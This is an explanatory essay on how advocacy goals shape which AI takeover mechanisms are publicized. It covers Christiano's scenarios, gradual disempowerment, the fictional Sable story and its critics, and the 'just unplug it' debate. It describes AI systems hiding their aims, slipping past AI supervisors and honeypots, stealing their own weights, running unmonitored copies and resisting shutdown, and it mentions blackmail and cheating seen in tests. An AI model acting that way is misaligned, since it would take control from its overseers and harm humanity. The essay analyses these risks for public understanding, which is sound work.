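# How advocacy goals shape which AI takeover mechanisms get publicized

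## What a takeover mechanism is and how the public versions are chosen

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers and campaigners have warned about it for years, and in 2026 the warnings reached ordinary news coverage. People who give these warnings can say only that a takeover could happen, or they can describe one of the many routes by which it would happen. Their choice of route matters because most people will only ever hear about the routes that get publicized.

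Most accounts of AI takeover begin with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan asked how such a system could be much worse than a bad employee. His guest was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the now standard method of training AI models from human feedback. Christiano said the comparison was not a bad one, but that if machines do nearly all the important mental work, it is as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. To take over, misaligned systems also need power, and accounts of takeover differ mostly in how the systems get it.

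### Possibility, mechanism and threat model

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* told general readers that a rogue AI could evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown, and might then develop biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. The article lists these abilities and harms without explaining what would happen first or why nobody would stop the AI.

A takeover mechanism is a particular sequence of steps by which a takeover happens. *What failure looks like*, an essay that Christiano published in 2019, gives an example. Governments automate their police, bureaucracies and armed forces until human control depends on a complicated system. Military leaders then issue an order, and the system doesn't carry it out. They panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same system and fails in the same way. Because the steps are spelled out, a skeptic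 can dispute a particular one, for example by arguing that the generals would surely keep a chain of command that works without computers, and a legislator can see which step a law might block.

A mechanism is usually based on a threat model, a researcher's account of how a harm could arise, including its causes and conditions. In the 2019 essay, the cause is training, in which developers search through huge numbers of candidate behaviors and keep the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because doing the job is a good way to get influence, so developers can't tell from good scores which kind of system they have. The condition is a society that relies so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. This threat model supports several mechanisms, including the ignored order and a cascade of failures that starts during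 a war or a serious cyberattack.

Finally, a scenario is a step-by-step story of one way the future could go, whether its writer means it as a forecast, an illustration or a recommendation. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a story has six steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the whole story has about a 26 percent chance of coming true. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 1 percent. Christiano accepted this in the essay, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely." The general risk can still be large, because the chances of the different paths add up. But hardly any writer of a detailed scenario expects events to go exactly as told, so asking "is this what you think will happen?" is a poor test of whether the writer is being honest.

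### Four families of mechanism

Researchers have not agreed on a list of routes to takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier schemes and calls their categories fairly subjective. One scheme sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational failures and rogue AIs, while another separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a definition of "loss of control" that policymakers could use. It compared the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with the International AI Safety Report and found significant differences, even though both documents came out of large consultations. The *Playbook* then built its own taxonomy, which grades outcomes by how severe they are and how hard they are to reverse. This is useful for preparing a response but does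 not explain how the outcomes come about.

A more relevant list appears briefly in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 essay ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). It describes the best-known stories as hard-takeoff horror, bureaucratic doom, economic drift among many systems, and power capture by a chief executive. Together with the research taxonomies, these stories suggest four families of takeover mechanisms.

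The most familiar takeover mechanism is a fast bid for power by one very capable system, often a superintelligence. That system may consist of many copies of the same model working together. The system hides its aims while it is weak and acts once people can no longer stop it. The International AI Safety Report would class this as active loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as AI systems behaving in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. In 2019 Christiano called this kind of sudden takeover the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe and thought real failure would probably look different.

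Humans can also lose control slowly, across many deployed systems, as they hand over decisions because they trust the machines or would lose too much by refusing. The same international report calls this passive loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the process its usual name and describes humans losing influence step by step as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles, with no single seizure of power. In Christiano's version, AI systems pursue measurable targets in harmful ways. Automated police reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints, and automated companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

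Another mechanism is competition among many AIs and firms. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* retells an account by the researcher Andrew Critch in which each system in the economy is acceptable to deploy when judged by itself. Together, the systems form a web of production that moves too fast for governments to follow, and its effective goal drifts away from anything compatible with human survival, without any system betraying anyone. This mechanism overlaps a good deal with the slow leak, and someone classifying mechanisms could reasonably merge the two, but they are worth separating because their remedies differ. Better training might fix a police system that suppresses complaints, but it does much less about a race that no competitor can safely leave.

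In the last family, a small group of people uses AI to seize power. This is not strictly an AI takeover, since people end up in charge, but it belongs with the others because writers describe them together, they share many of the same steps, and campaigners have to decide whether to present the threat as a machine or a person, such as a chief executive. Axios reduced the whole field to "two broad paths," humans weaponizing powerful AI and humans losing control of it, which leaves out the slow and competitive families.

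Some researchers think the imbalance is general. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes existing discussion as largely about hypothetical systems that could completely undermine human oversight, and Kulveit and colleagues contrast their idea with the abrupt takeovers "commonly discussed." Both papers make the case for gradual erosion, and describing the field as lopsided helps that case. A count is needed to tell whether the public record (the books, scenarios, films, briefings and news from which outsiders learn about takeover) is lopsided.

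### From a threat model to a headline

Christiano has explained the same idea to very different audiences over seven years. His 2019 essay supplied the threat model, and four years later he picked one scenario from it for a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He told fellow researchers that he had chosen the single most likely path to catastrophe and that it was not the only one. In that scenario, AI systems already run factories, write most code and would fight a war, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. Developers reward their systems for good results. A system that gets caught faking results may learn to stop faking, or it may learn to make sure nobody can ever lower its score. Taken to its extreme, the second lesson leads to disempowering the people who do the scoring. Christiano added that removing almost any one element of the talk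 would still leave some risk.

By November 2026, Christiano placed the danger in a burst of rapid progress at the leading AI companies, no longer in a world full of automated factories. In *Paul Christiano*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026), he gave maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within twelve months if developers do not slow down. He said the takeover risk over the same period looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk."

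Christiano already wrote in 2019 that with fast enough progress his expectations would move toward the stereotype, and that the same basic problems would then occur inside an AI lab. He now expects fast progress, which explains most of the change without assuming that he wanted a scarier story for a bigger audience. In the interview, he also argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since a rival could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. This policy would block the theft in his story, so he may have included the theft both because he believes it could happen and because it supports the policy.

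A day later, Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, recommended the episode to his readers and summarized the mechanism in one sentence. A swarm of rogue agents takes effective control of the company that made it and copies itself out, billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet, and then they overthrow the US government. He likened the beginning to a much worse version of that year's hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He kept Christiano's warning that the timing is highly uncertain, but chose the order of events, how much to compress them, and the comparison with something readers already knew about.

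Headline writers had even less room, and only one of the four headlines discussed here gives readers a step in a takeover to think about. Christiano had given three public lectures in Toronto the week before, in an annual series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) turned a remark about "most people in this room" into a statement about the reader and gave no mechanism. A day later, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) focused on one step, in which an AI resisting shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public until ordinary people could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government abusing it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) led with a metaphor and a three-year deadline. *OpenAI board member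 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) led with the number, turning a rough order of magnitude into an estimate.

The most lurid version came from Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*. In the sentence Wilkins quotes, Christiano put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" and included people whose lives would be disrupted by collateral damage, but the headline omits both details. Wilkins called the lecture bizarre and asked why someone who believed such things would sit on OpenAI's board, and was not trying to raise the alarm. Writers can select frightening details to ridicule a claim as well as to warn people, so a headline's tone is weak evidence of what its writer wanted.

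### Reasons for choosing one version

Editors mostly want readers, but people who set out to warn the public have other reasons for choosing which mechanisms to publicize. In persuasive selection, as the term is used below, they choose a mechanism by its expected effect on an audience. Three aims explain much of this selection.

- Answering an objection: the writer picks a mechanism that still works if the listener's reason for not worrying is correct.
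- Supporting a policy: the writer picks a mechanism with a step that the proposed law or treaty would block.
- Striking a tone: the writer picks a mechanism that a given audience will neither laugh at nor despair over.

The third aim can lead advocates to leave takeover out altogether. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force, and advises advocates to concentrate on nearer dangers such as poorly controlled military AI, partly because these are "an easier sell" to national security professionals, who tend to dismiss dramatic stories. Steckler also believes the nearer dangers are more likely.

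The choice of which version to publicize may affect policy as well as the audience's mood. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that each camp's story about AI narrows the range of policies that seem worth considering, with stories of extinction favoring centralized control. They base this on a close reading of one manifesto-style text from each of three camps. This method can show how a story and a policy fit together in those texts, but not that any government dropped an option because of a story.

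Someone who believes in ten takeover routes and describes only one has said nothing false, provided they do not present it as the only route or inflate its odds. Readers may still mistake that one story for a forecast, even if every line is defensible. A single sentence can prevent this. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, an essay from January 2025, states that it describes the writer's median scenario for catastrophe, not the median expectation overall. The article by Wilkins, by contrast, contains an outright error. Its opening suggests that a coin toss may be the best odds available of averting a takeover, but in the quotation that follows, Christiano gives those odds for building AI as fast and as carelessly as possible, which makes them his estimate for the bad case.

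Writers don't always choose a scenario to persuade. They may choose a story with one AI and one plan simply because it is shorter and easier to follow than a story about ten thousand firms. Readers can't easily tell which motive was at work. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that many scenarios seem designed to win over a reader who trusts humans to act competently, and that a realistic story would include more blundering. This is an inference from the finished stories, and their writers might explain their choices differently, as some have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells one extinction story at length, explain in an online supplement, *One Extinction Scenario*, that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several. They also write there that stories can be compelling in ways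 that dry reasoning cannot, so persuasion was part of their reason for including a scenario at all.

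## The case for telling one believable story

Yudkowsky and Soares have explained in unusual detail why they described an AI takeover through a story and why they chose that particular one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares leads. The first part of their 2025 book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The second part is three fictional chapters about an AI called Sable, and the third calls for an international halt. On the book's website, they answer questions about individual choices in the story, so readers can see which details they believe and which they picked for other reasons.

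A general argument for AI takeover leaves its audience to imagine how the takeover would happen. Part I has separate chapters on why trained systems come to pursue their own goals, why those goals will be odd, and why an AI with odd goals would prefer a world without people. A reader can accept every chapter and still not see how these things would combine in one company in one year. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story as an attempt to "give life to" those arguments. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that some people find the danger much more real once they have vividly imagined a particular path to ruin.

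A detailed story also gives critics specific claims to question. Reviewers have asked, for example, whether a company would really ignore a particular alarm, whereas nobody can check the sentence "a superintelligence would find a way." The paper concedes that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one.

Stories may reach people whom arguments would not. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has retold the Sable story on video, launched its YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a narrative (the AI 2027 scenario). *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argues that a wide audience will watch a compelling story before it trusts the people telling it, whereas a video on why AI might pose an existential risk could depend more on trust. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions demands more trust than a model with explicit assumptions.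 Both can be right, because believing a story takes much more trust than watching it.

### Sable in outline

A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and runs it on a set of hard mathematics problems, using a huge number of chips. Training has left Sable with a drive to gain knowledge and skill and to waste nothing. During the run, its thinking drifts into forms that the company's safeguards don't recognize, and it works out that it could pursue its aims better outside Galvanic's control. Kraus (2025) summarizes the rest of the story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare. Sable secretly steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence, covers the Earth with its industry and sends probes into space.

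The story is mostly about one very capable system's bid for power, but it includes elements of slower takeovers. In blogger Scott Alexander's retelling in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the pandemic leaves people dependent on AI for cures and labor. They give Sable enormous computing power and use barely monitored AI across the economy, and for a while things go fairly well.

### Five choices and the reasons for them

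Yudkowsky and Soares start their story as close to the present as they can because, they say, that makes it easier to write. They say they are uncertain whether anything like it will happen soon. A later date would have forced them to invent the years in between, and each invented detail would have been another possible mistake and another distraction.

Their website sketches three other ways the story could begin. In one, researchers find a breakthrough in memory or in learning from less data, and the resulting AIs are more general than any before. In another, progress stalls for years, people declare that the bubble has burst, and researchers find a better algorithm after a decade of tinkering. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and on an ordinary day the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could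 cut humans out. This opening is close to gradual disempowerment, so the authors don't treat the fast and slow families as rivals. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course.

In the same discussion of the opening, they admit that the story they told is "more plausible, and thus less realistic." They call a story plausible if readers will readily accept it, and realistic if it resembles what will actually happen. They expect the real future to be full of messy, contingent details, each of which would be hard to believe in a story. Someone who went back to 1925 to describe social media and obesity would have to explain many connected technologies to people who had mostly never driven a car or listened to a radio, and the true account would sound sillier than a tidy false one. They also point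 out that in 2025 xAI won a Defense Department contract and released a pornographic anime companion while its chatbot Grok was identifying as Adolf Hitler, and they doubt that anyone would have accepted this in a novel.

So they left out the strangeness they expect because it would have lost them readers. That is persuasive selection by the definition used here, though removing clutter is a mild form of it. Adding dangers they did not believe in would have been much worse, and nothing in the notes suggests they did this.

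Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful to answer an objection. If the company had stumbled into superintelligence with no precautions, they write in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, readers might have felt that the AI won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. Galvanic therefore uses AI supervisors to watch Sable and sets up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most reckless real companies would be much worse, and that those are the companies that matter, since superintelligence gets built wherever someone is willing to build it.

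*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* gives mixed reasons for why Galvanic still fails. It expects real companies to blunder sooner and more often. A story about more careful people would need a smarter AI further in the future, which is harder to write. It also argues that some company would eventually slip unless humanity stopped. Yet it calls the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, one of the weakest points in the story, because the plot would end if the company backed off at the first warnings. The story closely fits the policy its writers favor, since they want governments to step in at that same point, and a reader who asks how the disaster could have been avoided is led to the answer that AI development should have been halted.

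The choice of a single leading AI is partly their best guess about what will happen. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* compares AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction, which fizzles out if each neutron yields 0.98 neutrons and explodes if each yields 1.02, though the two reactions look almost identical. They suspect that a similar threshold separates today's models from AI that can develop its own technologies, and that one system will cross it first. They also chose a single AI because a story with many would fill up with factions and internal politics. They say their argument doesn't require one AI to be far ahead of the rest. *What if there are lots of different AIs?* argues that a thousand AIs that all care about slightly different strange things would be no better for people than one, unless at least some of them wanted people to flourish.

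Alexander was bothered most by "parallel scaling," an invented technique that gives Sable its lead by making it smarter the more chips it runs on. Astral Codex Ten calls it a deus ex machina. In Alexander's view, it moves the plot away from the future that more moderate worriers expect, in which many competing AIs improve over years, and toward the one MIRI expects, in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that the authors should defend the technique at length if they think it likely, and that if they don't, it unfairly tilts the story toward their view. He has a point. A skeptic can take Galvanic's caution as a concession, since it makes things harder for Sable than the authors believe reality would, but parallel scaling makes things easier for Sable on exactly the point where the authors and their better-informed critics disagree.

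Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed Sable's expansion to make the story more persuasive. They write in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from its first chapter to its last. They think this is entirely plausible but would have felt less so to readers. The slower version still did not persuade Alexander, who thought too many parts of the plot sounded kind of crazy, with its stolen money, secret copies and human admirers. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who said that people would never hand the economy over to a misaligned AI. In his view, they feel obliged to make Sable work for what real companies would simply give it.

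The ending is the part of the book least shaped by the need to persuade, though it reads the most like science fiction. A superintelligence pushes technology to its physical limits and boils the oceans by using them as coolant, and minds the size of stars appear. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this their best guess about what physics allows, and they defend it more directly as their own view than any other part of the book. They are less sure about the particular machines than they are that a superintelligence would end up somewhere near the limits. They also wanted to convey what is at stake, but writers concerned only with being believed would probably have stopped at the pandemic.

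Few readers will look all this up. The website's index to *Part II* shows only the opening line of each answer, so the explanation for using a single AI appears there as "In part because it's realistic." Readers see the admission that a single AI was also easier to write only if they open the page.

### The video retelling

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours released a video retelling of about forty minutes. Its makers' first video had drawn more than ten million views. Messinger and Floyd (2026) explain in *New Video* that they felt they had been talking around their central message and wanted for once to go through a whole argument for worrying about loss of control, which the book conveniently provided.

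They also published a list of their changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and marked each change with one or both of two reasons. The first is simplicity. The forty-minute video also had to cover the book's core arguments, so it had no room for repeated waves of the pandemic or a large suite of mathematics problems. The second is resemblance to current AI. The book's Sable reasons in long strings of numbers, while the video's reasons in words, as today's language models do. The video also replaces the book's single mind, spread over hundreds of thousands of chips, with many separate copies, and leaves out parallel scaling.

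Neither reason is that the new version is more likely. The makers say their changes are not a criticism of the realism of the book's choices, and that they wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. The new version is still useful, because most of the plot survives without the invention Alexander objected to. But the book's Sable escapes notice largely because nobody can read its thoughts. A Sable that thinks in words would seem easier to catch, so the video needs another explanation for why nobody catches it. Cutting for length also tends to remove causal explanations, which make up most of a takeover mechanism. One viewer who praised the production still couldn't tell how Sable had stopped its competitors or why it wanted humanity gone.

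Judging by the makers' documents, some of the authors' caveats came through better than others. The fictional label came through clearly, since 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) calls the scenario fictional and the video "our spin" on it. So did the idea that arguments matter more than plot. Messinger and Floyd say that the argument is not the only one for worrying about AI, and that the video covers where they disagree with the book and includes interviews with people with a range of views on it. The landing page for viewers, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to several hostile critiques. The admission that some details are there for convenience appears in the list of changes, which viewers have to follow a link to find.

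The caveat about probability fared worst. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *One Extinction Scenario* that it takes few choices to make any particular path very unlikely. Under a heading about how realistic the Sable story is, the landing page lists references for separate parts of the story, such as models that resist shutdown or seem to notice when someone is testing them. Those references can make each step more credible, but they provide little information about how likely the steps are to happen together, in that order.

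### One unlikely path, many paths

If, for illustration, each step in a ten-step story is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true. A writer can therefore find every step plausible and still think the story as a whole is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If ten such stories are independent and each has about an 11 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is about 68 percent. The ending they share is therefore probable, even though each story is unlikely.

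The stories are not independent, because every route to an AI takeover passes through some of the same steps. The AI must have goals that its developers did not intend, and it must be able to overcome people who resist. Suppose these two steps are among the ten in every story, and each step still has an 80 percent chance of holding. The chance that both shared steps hold is 64 percent. If they do, the chance that at least one of the ten stories completes its other eight steps is about 84 percent, so the overall chance that at least one story comes true is about 54 percent. If a skeptic puts the chance that both shared steps hold at 5 percent and changes nothing else, the overall chance drops to about 4 percent, and adding more stories that share those steps cannot raise it above 5 percent.

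Telling more stories, then, can show that the steps peculiar to one story are easy to replace, but not that the shared steps hold. The authors need a separate argument for the two shared steps, which are that the AI is hard to align and that it is powerful. They say that when readers try to write a happy ending, the result usually depends on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align, contrary to their Chapter 4, or unrealistically powerless, contrary to their Chapter 6.

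One can also calculate the probability of doom by starting from the ways humanity might survive. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a scheme with four "survival stories": AI progress stalls for technical reasons, society stops it, alignment works, or oversight works. Any one of these is enough for survival, so doom requires all four to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each chance is 80 percent, the probability of doom is about 41 percent; if each is 50 percent, it is about 6 percent. Neither framing is more correct, but each makes a different conclusion feel natural, and a reader who knows only a takeover story has seen only one of these framings.

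Skeptics can misuse long chains too. Alexander considers people who multiply a chance that smart AI takes decades to arrive by a chance that it spreads slowly, and conclude that nobody needs to worry for a century. He thinks it is hard to choose such numbers honestly and get less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full nightmare within ten years.

Experiments suggest that people tend to judge an event together with a plausible cause as likelier than the event alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviets would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The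 second event can't be likelier than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Students made the same mistake about a deadly flood in North America. They put the chance of the flood at 2.2 percent, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

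Adding a cause to an event makes it less probable but a better story. The forecasters in Istanbul read one sentence of added detail, while the Sable story runs to three chapters. Their results don't show that the error grows with length, because none of them read a book or a sentence saying "this isn't a prediction." But many of them used scenarios in their work and still made the error.

Yudkowsky has long known about this. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay for a general audience, he described the Istanbul result, concluded that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and asked readers how many details their favorite futurist adds. *Burdensome Details* (2007) took up the same theme. His caveats about Sable suggest that he remembers his own advice and has decided a story is worth the risk.

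Tversky and Kahneman also observed that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they judge an outcome that comes from a sequence of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that takeover could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, but they illustrate it with one story built from likely steps, so their readers might overestimate the chance of the Sable scenario and underestimate the chance of takeover by all the other routes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a single story could even lead someone who finds it silly and considers no others to underestimate that danger.

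### Can the general arguments carry the case?

Kraus's review questions the plot as well as the argument behind it. He sees each barrier that Sable slips past as a chance to stop it. Researchers could take warning signs more seriously, companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap, fast models could monitor a more capable one for signs of malice. He also finds the world around Sable oddly passive. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years.

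Yudkowsky and Soares placed Galvanic toward the paranoid end of the industry, so they and Kraus disagree about what counts as careful. Part of the dispute may be about timing, since Galvanic watches Sable during training and Kraus is complaining about what happens afterwards. Events have supported Kraus's objection that the story's public is unaware of the danger, since warnings of takeover are already in the news. Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that an aware public may still fail to act, but their story leaves out the period of public warnings.

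They usually reply to such objections that the general arguments in Part I "carry the case, as opposed to the story details." They argue that a superintelligence blocked from one channel would find another. They invite readers who find the story unpersuasive to write an equally detailed one in which everything goes well.

This reply mostly works against complaints about single details, because showing that a particular laboratory would have refused a particular order removes only one path out of many. It works less well in the middle of the story, because the authors kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible to make the plot easier to follow and believe. Sable is not yet a superintelligence at that stage, so the claim that it would always find another way is weakest there, and ordinary defenses of the kind Kraus lists could matter a great deal.

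The reply doesn't work against someone who rejects the general arguments, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they write for Mechanize, an AI company, and open by remarking that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They complain that the book gives parables instead of evidence. The chapter on why AIs would end up misaligned devotes some 800 words to a dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 to vignettes about another invented AI, and by their count it cites effectively no research showing that current training produces alien motives.

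Barnett and colleagues also argue that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that we can learn little about a chatbot's real goals from its friendliness, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could use the same reasoning to accuse a coworker of poisoning the homemade cookies they bring in, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. They say we are right to dismiss that idea unless we have specific evidence of a plot. If a theory makes testable predictions only about superintelligence, we can't check it until it is too late for the answer to matter.

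This is a serious criticism, but it is in tension with Barnett and colleagues' other argument, that the evidence is against the theory. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting, and that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found problems and patched them. If those facts count against Yudkowsky and Soares, the theory is testable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users as signs of alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognizably human failings. Both sides evidently think that the behavior of current models matters, but they disagree about how to interpret it. A fairer version of the charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have not said in advance what good behavior, short of superintelligence, would change their minds.

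Much of the remaining dispute is about whether developers get more than one try. The book argues that they must solve alignment before an AI can overpower humanity, with no second attempt afterwards. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft, could not easily be shut off but could not easily take over the world either. People could survive these AIs' mistakes and learn from them. Kraus, who is more sympathetic to the book, also says it does not make clear why the break would be so clean. This disagreement affects every takeover path. If the middle period is long and informative, the steps that the paths share become much less likely, however the details of Sable's story are changed. The story can't settle the dispute, because its use of parallel scaling assumes the sudden jump that the critics doubt.

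*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book by trying to reduce what it has to prove. On this reading, the book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of this. The distinction is real, and someone who thinks the claim is only 10 percent likely might still support a halt. But authors who state a claim without qualification in their title invite readers to think they are confident, and can hardly object when reviewers ask for arguments that justify that confidence.

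The reply defends the story, but the thesis still rests on the chapters in Part I that critics reject. Part I is meant to make the case, yet Yudkowsky and Soares wrote Part II because they expected a story to reach people whom dry reasoning would not. A reader alarmed mainly by Sable has therefore responded to the part that they say is not the evidence. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Aric Floyd, who hosts the 80,000 Hours video, came away from the book more worried than before, and he says he can't get Soares's analogy about a plane out of his head.

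Psychology research suggests a partial remedy. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65 percent of students thought that more men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had one at any age. When the question asked how many men out of a hundred, the share who made the error fell to 25 percent. People reason better when they can picture the whole set of cases. A book could help them do that by printing a few short alternative stories next to the long one, each starting somewhere different. Yudkowsky and Soares sketched three such openings, but they put them on the website, where readers have to look for them.

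## Answering "just unplug it"

Many people reject takeover stories before hearing the details. They reason that an AI runs on a computer, which needs electricity that people control, so people could switch a dangerous AI off. Some writers have chosen their mechanisms to answer this objection, and most of these mechanisms require the listener to accept much less than the Sable story does.

### The objection at its strongest

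In May 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a careful version of the argument in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Lee expects computers to match people at mental work eventually, and he finds it plausible that AI could speed up its own improvement. But he doubts that intelligence would turn into power, because a rogue AI would start with no workers, factories or raw materials, and other people would own everything it ran on.

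A superintelligence would also need people to keep it running. Large staffs constantly fix problems with electricity, phone networks and online platforms, even though these services look automatic to customers. Lee argues that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. Robots could not have replaced those workers in 2023, because most industrial robots did one job in one factory and also needed people to repair them.

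Lee thinks new weapons would not get an AI around this. The physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb, but building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use it. An AI with a similar idea would need helpers who kept a secret from their families for months or years. Lee finds it hard to imagine how an AI with no friends and no way to meet anyone in person could inspire such loyalty.

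Lee also looked at past cyberattacks on physical systems. A computer worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010, an attack in 2015 cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, and another closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. The Ukrainian utility restored power within hours by bypassing its computers. Lee concludes that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not an existential threat. At that scale, three attacks in about fifteen years would become roughly twenty a year, and one like the Ukrainian attack would cut off power to two million people. That would be worse than a nuisance, but he is right that it would fall far short of a takeover.

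Lee's case combines two claims that are easy to confuse, that people can switch AI off and that AI cannot survive without people. The second claim is a strong reply to any story in which an AI kills everyone early on, but a weaker reply to takeover in general, because an AI with lasting control could keep people working in the power stations. Dependence on people also gives a hostile AI a reason to wait until robots can do the repairs. Lee accepts that a takeover might become more plausible once robots do a large share of physical work, but he expects that to take decades and to leave plenty of time to change course.

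He still held the main objection in 2025, when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He added that people would have AI helpers too, because rival companies would probably match the first superhuman model within months. The rogue AI would therefore have to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI.

### Granting the skeptic almost everything

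Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known reply in his 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined." He wrote that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, and that he wanted to make it feel "more serious and real."

He gives up the assumptions that skeptics dislike. He first recaps the usual argument, in which a superintelligence invents weapons and manipulates people, and then says the danger does not depend on it. His AI has no body and can do only what a capable person working remotely could do. He also leaves aside why it would want to fight, and asks only who would win if, "for some weird reason," AI systems consistently worked together against humanity. If such ordinary AI could win, more capable AI could too.

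Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of AIs rather than their genius. Training a large AI model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever can train one human-level model can run a great many copies. Using estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, he assumed that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.15 × 10^21 per year.

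Copies running for a year = training compute ÷ compute one copy uses in a year = 10^30 ÷ (3.15 × 10^21) ≈ 317 million

Karnofsky rounds this to several hundred million. He points out that it is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies is proportional to training compute divided by the compute needed to run each copy, so a tenfold error in either input changes the answer tenfold.

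| Inputs | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | about 320 million |
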